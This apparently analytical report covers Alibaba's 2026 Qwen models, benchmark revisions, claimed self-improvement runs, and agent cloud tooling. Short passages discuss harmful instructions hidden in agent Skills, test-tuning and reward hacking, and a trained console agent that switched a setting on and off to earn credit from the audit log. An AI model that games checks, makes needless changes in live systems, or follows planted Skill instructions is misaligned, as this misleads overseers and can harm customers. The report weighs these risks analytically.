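When the model chose to answer a question, it was wrong about 17 times in 48, or more than a third of the time, so the 23 per cent is not the share of its answers that were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 33 on the same test, so it had a much better balance of right and wrong answers.

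Still, it is useful for an agent to decline to answer when it lacks information. If an agent writing a market report flags that a competitor's revenue is missing, the harness can give it a search tool. An invented figure would go into the report and probably into later calculations.

### Why the score fell from 56.6 to 46

Artificial Analysis revised the index several times between June and December 2026. Qwen3.7-Max's score fell by about ten points in the first revision, and other models' scores fell too.

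| Index version | In use from | Qwen3.7-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | 56.6 | – | 61.4 |
| 4.1 | 16 June | 46 | 56 | 56 |
| 4.1.1 | 6 August | 47 | 58 | 57 |
| 4.3 | September | – | 40 (open-weight version) | – |
| 4.3.2 or 5.0 | September or October | 29 | – | – |
| 5.0.2 | by December | – | 34 (September update) | – |

In the June revision, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced three tests with harder versions, dropped IFBench because leading models' scores on it had become too similar, and raised the weight of agent tasks from 25 to 34 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 57.2 to 46, almost exactly as much as Qwen3.7-Max. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the models that grade some of the answers, which raised most scores by less than a point. This is why some articles give Qwen3.7-Max a score of 46 and others 47.

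Individual tests changed scale as well. GDPval-AA has no answer key, so other AI models compare two pieces of work on the same task and pick the better one. Artificial Analysis converts the wins and losses into an Elo rating, as used in chess. Noqta lists Qwen3.7-Max at 1,546 on the first version of the test. The model had a rating of about 1,271 on the second version, which sets human experts at 1,000. Because the scales differ, the lower rating does not mean the model got worse.

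Raschka (2026), who maintains a gallery of model designs, warns that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models, so he stores the version and date with each score. By version 5.0, which came out in October, Artificial Analysis had replaced or updated all ten tests from May.

Scores within one version are comparable, though, and they look worse for Qwen3.7-Max than the May ranking. It trailed Opus 4.8 by about five points on version 4.0 and by ten on version 4.1. The removal of IFBench, one of Qwen3.7-Max's best tests, probably contributed. By Alibaba's own figures, Qwen3.7-Max scored 79.1 on it and Opus 4.8 scored 62.2. But the greater weight that version 4.1 gives to agent tasks matters more here, because Alibaba was selling Qwen3.7-Max as a foundation for agents.

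Artificial Analysis made the later revisions partly to stop developers from tuning their models to the tests. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20 to 40 per cent and removed GPQA Diamond as too easy. Because Qwen3.7-Max is now deprecated, Artificial Analysis measures it less often and no longer shows a current index score for it.

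### Qwen3.8-Max

Qwen3.7-Max had lost first place among Chinese models by 16 July, when the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3. According to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 57 and ranked third overall.

Alibaba responded within days by previewing Qwen3.8 at a conference in Shanghai and calling it "second only to Fable 5", Anthropic's leading model. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world's No.2 AI model* that the company had shown no benchmarks to support this. Alibaba's shares still rose by as much as 5.4 per cent.

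The company released Qwen3.8-Max on 2 August. It has 2.4 trillion parameters, uses 95 billion of them for each token, and accepts images and video as well as text. According to The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*, it scored 56 on the Intelligence Index, ten points more than Qwen3.7-Max on the same version of the index and one point less than Kimi K3. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, written after the August grading change, puts it fifth overall with 58.

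The largest gain came on GDPval-AA, where Qwen3.8-Max scored 1,739, 468 points above its predecessor. Under the standard Elo formula, that gap means the judges would prefer the newer model's work about 94 per cent of the time. But Qwen3.8-Max took 64 turns per task, compared with 14 for its predecessor. Its input grew even more, by a factor of 15, because the test resends the whole conversation to the model at every turn.

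Some of the gain therefore comes from persistence. Alibaba's own results are consistent with this. On the Qwen team's model card, the score on DeepSWE, a test of long programming jobs, rises from 21.6 to 56.6 between the two models, while the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, rises only from 92.4 to 92.6. Qwen3.8-Max seems to be much better at long tasks but not much more knowledgeable.

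The AA-Omniscience results support this reading. The new model still answered about 31 per cent of questions correctly, but it had gone back to guessing, and its hallucination rate rose from 23 to 40 per cent. By the same arithmetic as before, it got about 28 questions in 100 wrong instead of about 17, and its net score fell by ten points. An agent that takes 64 turns has more chances to catch a bad guess, but also more chances to build on it.

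Alibaba updated Qwen3.8-Max on 2 September. TechNode's *Alibaba upgrades Qwen3.8-Max with a new 0902 snapshot* (2026) reports that, according to Alibaba, the update ranked first on a leaderboard for front-end programming, which builds the part of software that users see. It looks weaker on a later index that is broader and harder. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* gives it a score of 34, compared with a median of 44 for comparable models, and a time of 43 minutes per task, compared with a median of about 12.

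### The self-improvement cycles

On 22 September, at its annual Apsara conference in Hangzhou, Alibaba reported that Qwen3.8-Max had improved itself. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* describes a month of fully automated work in which the model designed training pipelines, checked data, ran experiments and diagnosed errors. The model completed 33 cycles and raised its score on the Intelligence Index from 40 to 45.

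The starting point is credible because Artificial Analysis independently scored the open-weight version of Qwen3.8-Max at 40 on version 4.3 of the index that month. A five-point gain was also meaningful on that scale, where the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.

It is less clear what the gain consisted of. Five points over 33 cycles averages 0.15 points per cycle, too little to distinguish from chance in any single cycle. If Alibaba tested many versions and kept the one with the highest score, some of the improvement would be luck. The model may also have learned to do well on these particular tests. Tests without private questions or answers made up 55 per cent of version 4.3, so an automated search could have found training data that closely resembled them. Alibaba could address both concerns by publishing the scores after each cycle, along with results on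 tests not used in the search.

The company called the work "recursive self-improvement". In the strong sense of the term, each new model does research better than the one before, so progress speeds up. Alibaba reported one total for the month, so it is unclear whether later cycles achieved more than earlier ones. The model may only have automated a month of post-training, the tuning that follows initial training on large amounts of text. That would still be valuable, because skilled people normally do this work.

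Alibaba described a second experiment, in chip design, that lasted more than 60 hours. The model made over 10,000 calls to design software and cut the area of a chip component by 42 per cent with no loss of performance. As in the 35-hour kernel run, software could measure each attempt.

### Qwen4-Max

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November, after a limited preview that began on 11 November. It has 2.4 trillion parameters, the same number as Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba said the model beat Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks.

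The detailed results are mixed, as Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports from Alibaba's charts:

| Test | Qwen4-Max | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 75.7 | 74.2 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 48.5 | 59.6 | 67.2 |

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, so the gap to Kimi K3.1 is about 12 tasks. Artificial Analysis had run the same test on other models in September and measured 59.1 for GPT-6 Astra, 52.0 for Fable 5.1 and 49.0 for Claude Opus 5. The comparison is rough because the harness and settings may differ from Alibaba's, but it puts Qwen4-Max close to Opus 5 and a little behind Fable 5.1, which Alibaba said its model had beaten on coding.

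None of Alibaba's launch figures for Qwen4-Max comes from independent testing. Artificial Analysis now recommends the model as the replacement for Qwen3.8-Max. The September update of Qwen3.8-Max scores ten points below the median for its price class on the current index. Qwen4-Max would need to improve on that update by as much as Qwen3.8-Max improved on Qwen3.7-Max just to reach the median.

### Open and closed weights

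Published accounts disagree about which of these flagships had open weights, though Alibaba's own releases settle most of the disagreement. The Next Web, which published Stan's article, contrasted Qwen4-Max with "earlier Qwen flagships" in its summary, as if those had been open. Artificial Analysis lists the September update of Qwen3.8-Max as proprietary, while *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* calls the model open.

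| Model | Date in 2026 | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | January | Closed |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 16 February | Open |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May | Closed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August | Text-only version open from 12 August |
| Qwen3.8-Max-0902 | September | Closed |
| Qwen4-Max | November | Closed |

Models with "Max" in their names had been closed since the line began in January 2025. The August release was the first open release of a Max-class model, according to the Qwen team's model card. The downloadable version, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, cannot process images or run with reasoning turned off, and it handles about 262,000 tokens by default instead of a million. Alibaba kept the full version for its own service, so sources can call Qwen3.8-Max either open or proprietary and be partly right.

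The licence requires a company to credit Qwen if its product has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. A company needs a separate licence if it earns over $50 million a year from selling access to the model or from a coding assistant built on it. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B has no such conditions. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* notes that developers may modify and resell it.

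Alibaba did move towards closed models in the spring, just below the Max line. In February, it published the weights of a model with 397 billion parameters. In April, the largest open model in the next generation had 35 billion, according to Qwen's list of releases, while Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview stayed closed. Alibaba also began charging for Qwen Code, its command-line programming tool.

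*Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* connects this turn with the departures from the Qwen team's leadership and concludes that Alibaba now wanted revenue more than reach. The timing partly fits, since Lin Junyang left in early March, between the February and April releases, and Zhou Jingren, previously Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, became the group's chief AI architect. But the Max models were already closed under Lin, and Alibaba opened one of them under Zhou. Competition better explains what Alibaba did in August. Moonshot and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, had been trading the lead among open models in Alibaba's absence, and Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 just after Kimi K3 appeared.

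Developers have a commercial reason to keep weights closed. Once the weights are public, any cloud company can run the model and charge less than its developer, because it has no training costs to recover. The $50 million clause in the August licence looks like an attempt to publish the weights while keeping the commercial benefits of closed ones. Closed weights also protect safety measures. Alibaba removed data on attack skills from Qwen4-Max's cybersecurity training and added training against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Keeping the weights closed stops people from downloading the model and training these limits away, and lets the company that hosts it watch for misuse.

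The main argument for open weights is that they make customers more independent. A business can choose a host that keeps none of its data, or run the model on its own machines, which may matter to firms abroad that do not want to send documents to a Chinese supplier. Few could host Qwen3.8-Max themselves, because at one byte per parameter its weights take up 2,400 gigabytes, more than eleven of Alibaba's forthcoming Zhenwu V900 chips can hold. Most customers would benefit indirectly, through competition between hosts and smaller models derived from the large one.

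Open weights also protect customers when a developer replaces its models, as Alibaba did with its flagship twice in the six months after the Singapore conference. A company that built its agents on the August weights can keep running that model indefinitely, whereas Qwen3.7-Max is usable only while Alibaba offers it.

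## Cloud products that agents can operate

Alibaba Cloud built its Skills portal to let agents operate a company's servers and databases, which even the most capable model cannot do on its own.

Web console menus suit people, but agents need functions they can call. *Inside Alibaba's Agentic Cloud* (Liao, 2026) adds that agents also need feedback on the system's state, clear limits on their permissions, and a record of what they did.

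A function here is a named operation with defined inputs and a defined result. The console's form for creating an alert could become a function that takes a server ID, a condition and a recipient, and returns either the new alert's ID or an error. Cloud companies have for years offered most of these functions to programmers through application programming interfaces (APIs). But a model may rely on an old version of a function in its training data and leave out an input that has since become compulsory. The portal offers packages of current instructions for each product so that the agent does not have to rely on the model's training data.

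### Skills and MCP

A Skill is a package of instructions, scripts and reference files that an agent loads when a task needs it. Alibaba Cloud (2026) describes Agent Skills as an open standard, and its portal lists compatible harnesses from several companies, including Claude Code, Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw. Typically, the harness first shows the model only the name and a short description of each installed Skill. If a Skill fits the task, the model reads its full instructions and follows them with the tools it already has, often a command line.

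The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects a harness to outside programs called MCP servers. Each server sends a list of its tools, with each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. The model chooses a tool and writes a tool call, which the harness passes to the server. The server then carries out the call and returns the result.

The main difference is that the model reads a Skill, whereas an MCP server is a running program that acts on requests. A Skill for alerts might include an instruction to check that the servers' health checks are on, because otherwise the alert will never fire, but the model can still overlook it. An MCP server might offer a tool for creating alerts and reject any call without a threshold, but it would not necessarily prompt the model to look at the health checks first. The two work well together, since a Skill can specify which MCP tools to call and in what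 order.

In its Singapore announcement, Alibaba Cloud said the portal converts common functions of its products into both formats.

### One request, step by step

One example in the portal's documentation involves a load balancer, a service that spreads incoming traffic over several servers. The load balancer in the example has two servers and no monitoring. The user asks the agent to create a rule in CloudMonitor, Alibaba's monitoring product, that sends an alert to a group on DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace chat app, as soon as either server is unhealthy. The request includes the load balancer's ID and a webhook, a web address that software can use to post messages to the group.

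The agent first needs the right Skill. The user can browse the portal by product and copy an installation command, or let the agent search. The agent can search with *alibabacloud-find-skills*, an Alibaba Cloud Skill that looks through the official collection by keyword or category using the company's command-line program. Claude Marketplaces' *Alibabacloud Find Skills* adds that the Skill works in English and Chinese and tries again if the first search finds nothing.

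The agent can then read the Skill before installing it, but Alibaba Cloud makes this step optional. The company also recommends an installation command that skips the confirmation question, because an agent could otherwise get stuck waiting for an answer. Skipping the question removes a chance for a person to check what the agent is about to load, and attackers hide harmful instructions in some Skills. Installing only from the official collection lowers the risk.

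Next, the agent needs credentials. At least one official Skill, Alibaba Cloud's *alibabacloud-data-agent-skill* (2026), uses a "default credential chain", in which the software looks for a key or temporary login in a fixed series of places and uses the first one it finds. An earlier version used explicit access keys. The newer method is safer because the secret does not have to appear in commands the model writes.

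The agent's credentials determine what it can do. For this job, it needs permission to read the load balancer's settings and to create alert contacts and rules. With an administrator's credentials, it could also delete the load balancer. Customers set these limits in Alibaba's permission system, and it is easy to set them too loosely. The same update to the data Skill, for example, fixed problems with wildcards in its permission policy. A wildcard covers every operation whose name matches a pattern, which is often more than a task requires.

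The webhook address also works as a credential, because it contains an access token. In Alibaba's example, the user pastes the address into the request, so it goes to the company that runs the model and stays in the conversation history. Someone who obtained it might be able to post false alerts to the group.

Alibaba Cloud says the agent then looks up information, adds the alert rule and configures the DingTalk message, but does not list the individual calls. The agent would probably start by reading the load balancer's settings and the health of its two servers. It would then register the webhook as a contact, create a rule that combines the measurement, threshold and contact, and read the rule back to confirm it exists. A careful agent would also send a test message, because a mistyped webhook would prevent alerts from arriving even if the rule was saved correctly.

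Several official Skills also make the agent label its calls. Alibaba Cloud's *alibabacloud-dataworks-data-ops* (2026) requires the agent to switch the command-line program to an "AI mode" and attach the Skill's name before running any command. Alibaba Cloud's *alibabacloud-cli-guidance* (2026) requires the agent to switch this mode off when it finishes, even after an error. The labels let the company tell which Skill a call came from, which should help it find Skills that often fail.

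The documentation mentions manual confirmation for "key operations" but does not define the term. The reliability of this safeguard depends on how it is enforced. If it is only an instruction in a Skill, it works only when the model follows it. A harness can pause before every command, but users who find this tedious often turn it off. Permissions apply regardless of what the model does, so a company that never wants an agent to delete a database should withhold that permission rather than rely on confirmation.

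The portal is free, but customers pay Alibaba Cloud's normal rates for anything the agent creates or uses, as well as for the model's tokens. One alert rule should cost little. In another of the documentation's examples, the user gives the agent a link to a ready-made design and asks it to deploy all of it, and a mistake could leave the customer paying for unwanted servers. The portal still charges for resources, but in July Feifei Li predicted that customers would come to pay agent services for results instead, as 赵 reports in *阿里云WAIC论坛*.

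### What was new in May

The portal predates the conference. Alibaba Cloud last updated the documentation page with the load balancer example on 10 April, more than six weeks before the Singapore launch, and public directories listed some of the Skills by 30 March. The company presented the portal as a launch in both Hangzhou and Singapore, but customers could already have used at least part of it.

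The May announcements added the figure of more than 60 products and the MCP-compatible formats, neither of which appears on the April page, though some of that may have existed earlier. For customers outside China, the conference seems to have been mainly a first big promotion of a service that was still growing.

Early use was modest, judging by public directories. Claude Marketplaces lists about 1,900 installations of the search Skill. Vibe Index's *alibabacloud-das-agent* lists 218 installations of a database Skill and 134 items in the official collection. These directories do not count installations made by other routes, so actual use was probably higher.

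### Agents for individual products

In May, Alibaba Cloud mentioned agents for its database, big data, operations and security products but did not name them. Its other material suggests which agents it meant.

The likely candidates for databases are DAS Agent and RDS Copilot, an assistant for the company's managed relational databases. Both are available as Skills. Alibaba Cloud's *alibabacloud-rds-copilot* (2026) belongs to the same official collection as the search Skill, so a customer can presumably use RDS Copilot from a general agent such as Claude Code without opening the console.

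The big data Skill works with DataWorks, which runs data-processing jobs. The Skill can manage scheduled, on-demand and triggered jobs and create alert rules for them, but it does not handle continuous streams of data. FutureCIO reports that Alibaba Cloud also added an agent function to its threat detection product to help detect, analyse and respond to attacks. That function probably dates from September 2025.

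According to Alibaba Cloud (2026), its operations agent, STAROps, combines a system's logs, performance measurements and records of how each request travelled between services in one data model, and maps which parts of the system depend on which. If a shop's checkout page becomes slow, for example, the agent could follow the map from the page to the payment service, and from there to a database that has run out of connections.

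STAROps can answer questions in a chat window, or a person can set it a goal once and leave it to carry out inspections, handle faults and check the repairs. Companies can also give each agent its own area of responsibility and permissions. Alibaba Cloud released a useful set of more than 700 operations scenarios for testing such agents, but the announcement did not include STAROps' score on them.

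### How well an agent handles the console

The best evidence on whether agents can operate Alibaba's cloud comes from the company's own researchers. In *AliyunConsoleAgent*, Rong, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to use the console by clicking, as a person would. The agent checks documentation, because Alibaba keeps changing the console and the written instructions fall out of date. Rong and colleagues estimate that keeping up would take four million inspections a year at about 1.6 hours each, enough work for more than 3,000 full-time employees. People currently do less than one per cent of these inspections.

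At each step, the agent receives a screenshot with numbered labels on the buttons and fields, text from the page, and a list of its earlier actions. It writes its reasoning and then clicks or types. It can also declare the task finished or impossible, or request a missing resource, which a separate coding agent creates.

Missing resources were a large part of the problem. An agent cannot change a database's settings in an account that has no database, and during training that failure looks the same as a bad decision. Rong and colleagues therefore set up the necessary servers, databases and networks before each attempt. On tasks involving Alibaba's virtual servers, this raised the success rate from 33.81 per cent in empty accounts to 84.39 per cent.

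The training had two stages and started from an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion parameters that can read images. In the first stage, the model learned to imitate about 160,000 single steps, taken from successful runs by stronger models and from its own exploration of the console. In the second, it learned by reinforcement. It attempted each task 16 times, and the software compared each attempt with the average for that task:

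advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each failure about −0.58. A success therefore has a larger advantage on a hard task, where successes are rare, than on an easy one. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, the advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

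Where possible, the software used Alibaba's audit log, which records changes to an account, to check whether an attempt had succeeded. Otherwise, two language models judged the attempt, and the software used it only if they agreed. Checking the log is a good defence against reward hacking, since an agent cannot create a log entry just by claiming to have finished.

The benchmark has 278 tasks from 12 products. Of these, 202 are hard, drawn from procedures that had often failed in earlier use, and 76 are typical of the normal workload. Every model attempted each task three times, and every result was determined from the audit log.

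| Model | Cost per task (yuan) | Average success (%) | Succeeded at least once in three attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B, before training | 0.56 | 43.28 | 60.79 |
| AliyunConsoleAgent, after imitation only | 0.56 | 56.89 | 72.66 |
| AliyunConsoleAgent, after both stages | 0.56 | 63.52 | 75.18 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.97 | 57.69 | 72.66 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2.70 | 60.79 | 73.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.50 | 62.08 | 76.09 |
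| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 7.00 | 65.34 | 79.86 |

AliyunConsoleAgent scored 1.82 percentage points below the best general model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from 1.27 points in the small model's favour to 7.39 points in Gemini's, so the two may be equally good, or Gemini may be clearly better. It did better when any one of three attempts was enough.

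The cost saving is more certain. At 0.56 yuan per task instead of 7.00, the trained model is 92 per cent cheaper than Gemini, so four million inspections would cost about 2.2 million yuan instead of 28 million. Compared with Alibaba's own Qwen3.6-Plus, the saving is only 42 per cent. These figures cover only running the model, not the servers and databases that each test needs, and Rong and colleagues acknowledge that frequent tests of expensive products would cost too much.

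Alibaba had already used stronger general models for this work, checking more than 54,000 procedures between June 2025 and January 2026. Product teams confirmed 4,399 of the defects the models found, about one for every twelve procedures. The cheaper model was still in limited testing when Rong and colleagues wrote.

### What the failure rate means for unattended use

With a success rate of 63.52 per cent, the agent failed more than a third of the time. A job that required three such tasks to succeed would be completed only about a quarter of the time, assuming the failures were independent.

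Retrying helps less than it would if attempts were independent. With a 63.52 per cent chance of success on each attempt, independent attempts would complete about 95 per cent of tasks within three tries. Only 75.18 per cent were completed, because 69 of the 278 tasks failed all three times. Even among the 76 typical tasks, about one in six failed every time.

In some ways, these results understate what the agent can do. Most of the tasks were designed to be hard, and the largest group of failures came from missing or wrongly prepared resources, such as a backup that takes 24 hours to appear, which a customer's own account would usually contain. Newer models would probably score higher as well. But the agent also made plain mistakes, sometimes stopping before the final confirmation, entering a wrong value or doing the opposite of what the instructions asked.

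The type of task matters more than the exact failure rate. When an agent checks documentation in a test account, a failure usually wastes one run. Software then deletes whatever the agent created, and product teams review the defects the agent reports. In a company's live account, a failed attempt may leave half a configuration behind, and the second attempt starts from there. The customer also has to know that the attempt failed, but few customers have a separate check for every task like the benchmark's. An agent with this failure rate could reasonably draft changes for a person to approve, but it should not make important changes to a live system alone.

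Rong and colleagues asked the agent to switch off automatic renewal for a database where it was already off. The version trained only by imitation did nothing and failed. The fully trained version switched renewal on and then off again, and passed. The researchers count this success as advanced reasoning. It is the right behaviour for testing whether the instructions work, but in a customer's account, doing nothing would have been better. The audit log can confirm only actions that leave an entry, so the training probably encouraged the agent to make a change when none was needed.

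Callable functions should avoid some of these failures. An agent that creates an alert with a command cannot click the wrong item in a slow-loading menu. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) offers some outside support by comparing agents that operate mobile phones through typed commands with agents that use the screen. On one benchmark, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 completed 71.8 per cent of the tasks using commands, compared with 69.3 per cent for the best screen-based agent that the researchers ran themselves. The two agents used different models, so the interface may not explain the gap. In addition, 13 of the 116 tasks could not be done with commands.

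An agent that calls functions could still enter a wrong value or misunderstand a request. Alibaba has not published a success rate for agents that use its Skills. The same 278 tasks would make a good test, since the audit log records a change whether the agent clicked a button or called a function.

### Sandboxes, memory, data and automated operations

Alibaba Cloud promised four improvements to the environment agents run in: lightweight sandboxes, memory across tasks, easier movement of data, and automated operations. Products for all four existed by December, although some predated the promise.

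A sandbox is an isolated computing environment. If an agent's faulty script deletes every file it can reach, only the files in the sandbox are lost. Agents need many sandboxes for short periods, so these have to start quickly and cost little when idle. AgentRun, which Alibaba Cloud released in December 2025, provides them on top of Function Compute, a service that runs customers' code without requiring them to manage servers. A sandbox does not protect anything the agent can reach with valid credentials, such as a database it has permission to delete, which is another reason to keep permissions narrow.

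Memory across tasks lets an agent use what it learned in an earlier session. Without it, an agent that learned on Monday that a company never restarts its servers during business hours would have to learn this again on Tuesday. Alibaba Cloud offers a managed memory store, AgentLoop MemoryStore, and has shown how to connect it to OpenClaw. Such systems generally save facts from past conversations, search them when a new task starts, and add the relevant ones to the text given to the model. They can also retrieve wrong or outdated facts, so companies need to be able to inspect and delete what is stored.

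The promise about data was the vaguest. Its clearest result was Context Lake, which Alibaba Cloud launched in Shanghai on 2 December. It gathers a company's documents, business data, conversation records and feedback from agents' work, and offers them to agents through Skills, MCP or an API. Several agents can share this knowledge, subject to permissions. IT之家's *阿里云升级AgentCore并推出多款新工具，每单交付耗时降低约75%* (2026) reports two customer results from Alibaba. The baby products retailer Kidswant supports more than 300 agents with the service and saw sales per customer rise by nearly 6.6 per cent. The social media company Xiaohongshu cut the time it spends on recurring problems by 30 per cent. The sales figure in particular is weak evidence, because sales depend on many other things and Alibaba gave no comparison with similar shops or customers without the service.

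STAROps handles automated operations. It can also monitor the systems that other agents run on, which is useful because a single agent request may involve several models, tools and databases.

### From AgentRun to AgentCore

Alibaba Cloud presented these products under several names during the year.

| Date | Product | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AgentRun | Building and running individual agents |
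| 20 May 2026 | AgentTeams, AgentLoop and STAROps | Coordination, monitoring and operations; AgentTeams by invitation only |
| 20 July | Agent-Native Cloud suite | AgentTeams and AgentLoop offered alongside AgentRun |
| 14 August | Agent Studio | Managed running of agents, with search, memory and shared keys for MCP services |
| 22 September | AgentCore | One platform for building, running and managing agents |
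| 2 December | AgentCore upgrade | Tracing across agents, automatic tuning and comparison of versions |

Alibaba (2026) called AgentTeams and AgentLoop new when it presented the July suite, but Alibaba Cloud had shown both in Hangzhou on 20 May. The products differed between May and July mainly in their stage of development. In May, the company expected AgentLoop's evaluation functions to enter public testing in June.

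In AgentTeams, a leader agent splits up a task and tracks its progress while worker agents do the parts. The agents communicate over Matrix, an open messaging standard, so people can read the messages like a group chat and step in. The agents can run on different harnesses, including OpenClaw and Claude Code. They hold no credentials of their own because a gateway checks each request and controls access, which is an improvement on an agent that runs with whatever keys it finds on a user's computer.

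AgentLoop records each model call, tool call and result, along with the tokens used. It then scores the agent's work and helps developers test changes to the agent's instructions or Skills. For example, if an agent starts failing at a certain kind of order, a developer can find the step where it goes wrong, rewrite the Skill and rerun the failed orders.

Agent Studio came next, on the developer platform that Alibaba calls Bailian in China and Model Studio abroad. Pandaily's *Alibaba Cloud's Ambition Is Not Agent Builder* (2026) describes it as an attempt to take over the dirty work of running agents. Agent Studio overlaps with AgentRun, which could easily have confused customers choosing between them in August.

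AgentCore, announced at the Apsara conference, combines most of these functions. Alibaba Cloud describes it as a platform for managing agents throughout their life cycle. It saves the state of long tasks so that interrupted agents can resume, and it offers separate sandboxes for code, web browsing and general work. Each agent has its own identity with limited permissions. Agents call other systems through a gateway, which supplies the credentials and enforces usage limits.

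The platform accepts agents that companies build themselves and commercial ones such as Claude Code and Codex. This is sensible because few large companies will use only Alibaba's agents.

In a Chinese-language account of the launch, Alibaba Cloud claims a task completion rate above 99 per cent, interception of more than 99 per cent of unauthorised actions, and total costs up to 70 per cent lower. It does not describe the tasks, the attacks or the baseline for costs. The completion rate probably means tasks ran to the end, because the company attributes it to recovery from interruptions. An agent can finish a task and still do it wrong, so the figure does not contradict the much lower success rates Rong and colleagues measured. The interception rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the agents tried to do, and a single missed action can be serious if it deletes customer data.

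The December upgrade focused on software development. Zhou Qi, who runs the company's platform for cloud applications, said a new feature takes about 20 days from request to release, and programming takes only two of those days. Making programming ten times as fast would save less than two days. Alibaba Cloud launched two products, AutoWonder and a commercial counterpart, that connect agents to a company's existing systems for requests, code, testing and release. Alibaba Cloud says the products cut delivery time per job by about 75 per cent, which would reduce 20 days to five, but it has not said how many jobs it measured or how difficult they were.

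Amazon Web Services (AWS) already had a similar product with nearly the same name, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* show that Amazon was adding options to this product in May 2026, when Alibaba Cloud was promising better environments for agents. Customers could attach up to five shared file systems to an agent's harness, so files remained available between sessions. AWS also lets companies place agents inside larger workflows with a step for human approval. The workflow software enforces that step, so the model cannot skip it.

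The two products otherwise seem to have much the same purpose, though Alibaba puts more emphasis on teams of agents that employees supervise through chat. The analyst firm Omdia named Alibaba Cloud one of five leaders among twelve vendors of agent-building platforms and gave it the top rating in five of seven categories, which suggests its range of features is competitive. A customer deciding whether to let agents change a live system would learn more from the two companies' success rates on the same tasks.

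## Qwen Cloud, the new model platform, and what agents cost to run

Qwen Cloud lets an agent choose an AI model, send it work and collect the result, much as the Skills portal lets it work with servers and databases. People can do the same on a website. Either way, Alibaba charges for the tokens, images or seconds of video, and a long agent task can use many more tokens than the agent's owner expects.

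### A new entrance to an existing service

Alibaba already sold access to its models through Model Studio when Qwen Cloud appeared. Qwen Cloud's *Step into the AI-Native Momentum* (2026), the conference's web page, called the new platform "a brand-new form of model services" and listed Model Studio beside it in the exhibition. Qwen Cloud differs mainly in how customers get access. It has its own site, accepts a GitHub account or an email address, and lets people try models without entering a credit card.

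The underlying service seems to be the same. LiteLLM, software that lets developers call many companies' models in the same way, handles Qwen Cloud with the code it already used for DashScope, Alibaba's older programming interface. Existing DashScope keys still work. According to LiteLLM's *QwenCloud and Qianwen AI Platform (Qwen models)*, Alibaba has since unified the DashScope, Bailian and Model Studio brands as QwenCloud abroad and Qianwen AI Platform in mainland China. Alibaba's own price list still refers to Model Studio, so the renaming is incomplete.

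The simpler login has a drawback for companies. Qwen Cloud's *Account & access* explains that Alibaba Cloud customers can log in only with their main account, not with the restricted sub-accounts that companies create for employees. A company that keeps its main account for rare administrative work would have to make an exception or register separately. Qwen Cloud does let managers set limits on each workspace and key, which apply after login.

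### One video, made three ways

A shop owner who wants a five-second video from a photograph of a teapot could compare the video models on Qwen Cloud's website by price and features, then try one in the browser. The owner would request an API key only if the shop's own software will make more clips later. Around the launch, Qwen Cloud listed a text-to-video model at 0.1 per second, presumably in US dollars, so a five-second clip would cost about 50 cents.

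The second entry point is a command-line program for scripts and automated workflows. QianWenAI's *QianWen CLI* documents the version for mainland China. A script can use it to list the models that produce video, look up the details of one, and check how much free quota is left. The program returns JSON and exits with a fixed code for each type of failure, such as 2 for a login problem, so a script does not have to interpret error messages written for people.

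The documentation lists no command that makes a video, so the script would have to call the API for that step. Model Studio, the older platform, has a separate command-line program, also built for agents, which looks more complete for this job. Alibaba Cloud shows it turning a picture into a video with a single command.

The third entry point is for agents. The owner pastes a sentence into Claude Code or a similar harness, asking it to read Qwen Cloud's instructions and install its Skills. There are seven Skills, for text, vision, images, video, speech, choosing a model and managing keys. The owner then attaches the photograph and asks for the clip.

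Qwen Cloud's *Qwen Video Generation*, the text of the video Skill, sets out what the agent should do next. The agent identifies the job as animating a single image and uses the recommended model for that, unless the owner has named one or the choice depends on price. It checks that an API key exists without displaying it, then runs a script that uploads the photograph to temporary storage and submits the job. Video takes a while to make, so the service first returns only a task number. The script checks every 15 seconds whether the video is ready and downloads it when it is, or stops after ten minutes. Finally, the agent confirms that the file exists and is not empty.

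That last check would not catch a video in which the teapot grows a second spout. The agent could use the vision Skill to check the result, but the video Skill does not require this, and a bad clip presumably costs as much as a good one. The video Skill also forbids the agent to guess prices and refers the user to the price page. This avoids invented figures, but an owner who asks for 200 clips may not see the cost until afterwards. Qwen Cloud plans to add a Skill for checking usage and bills.

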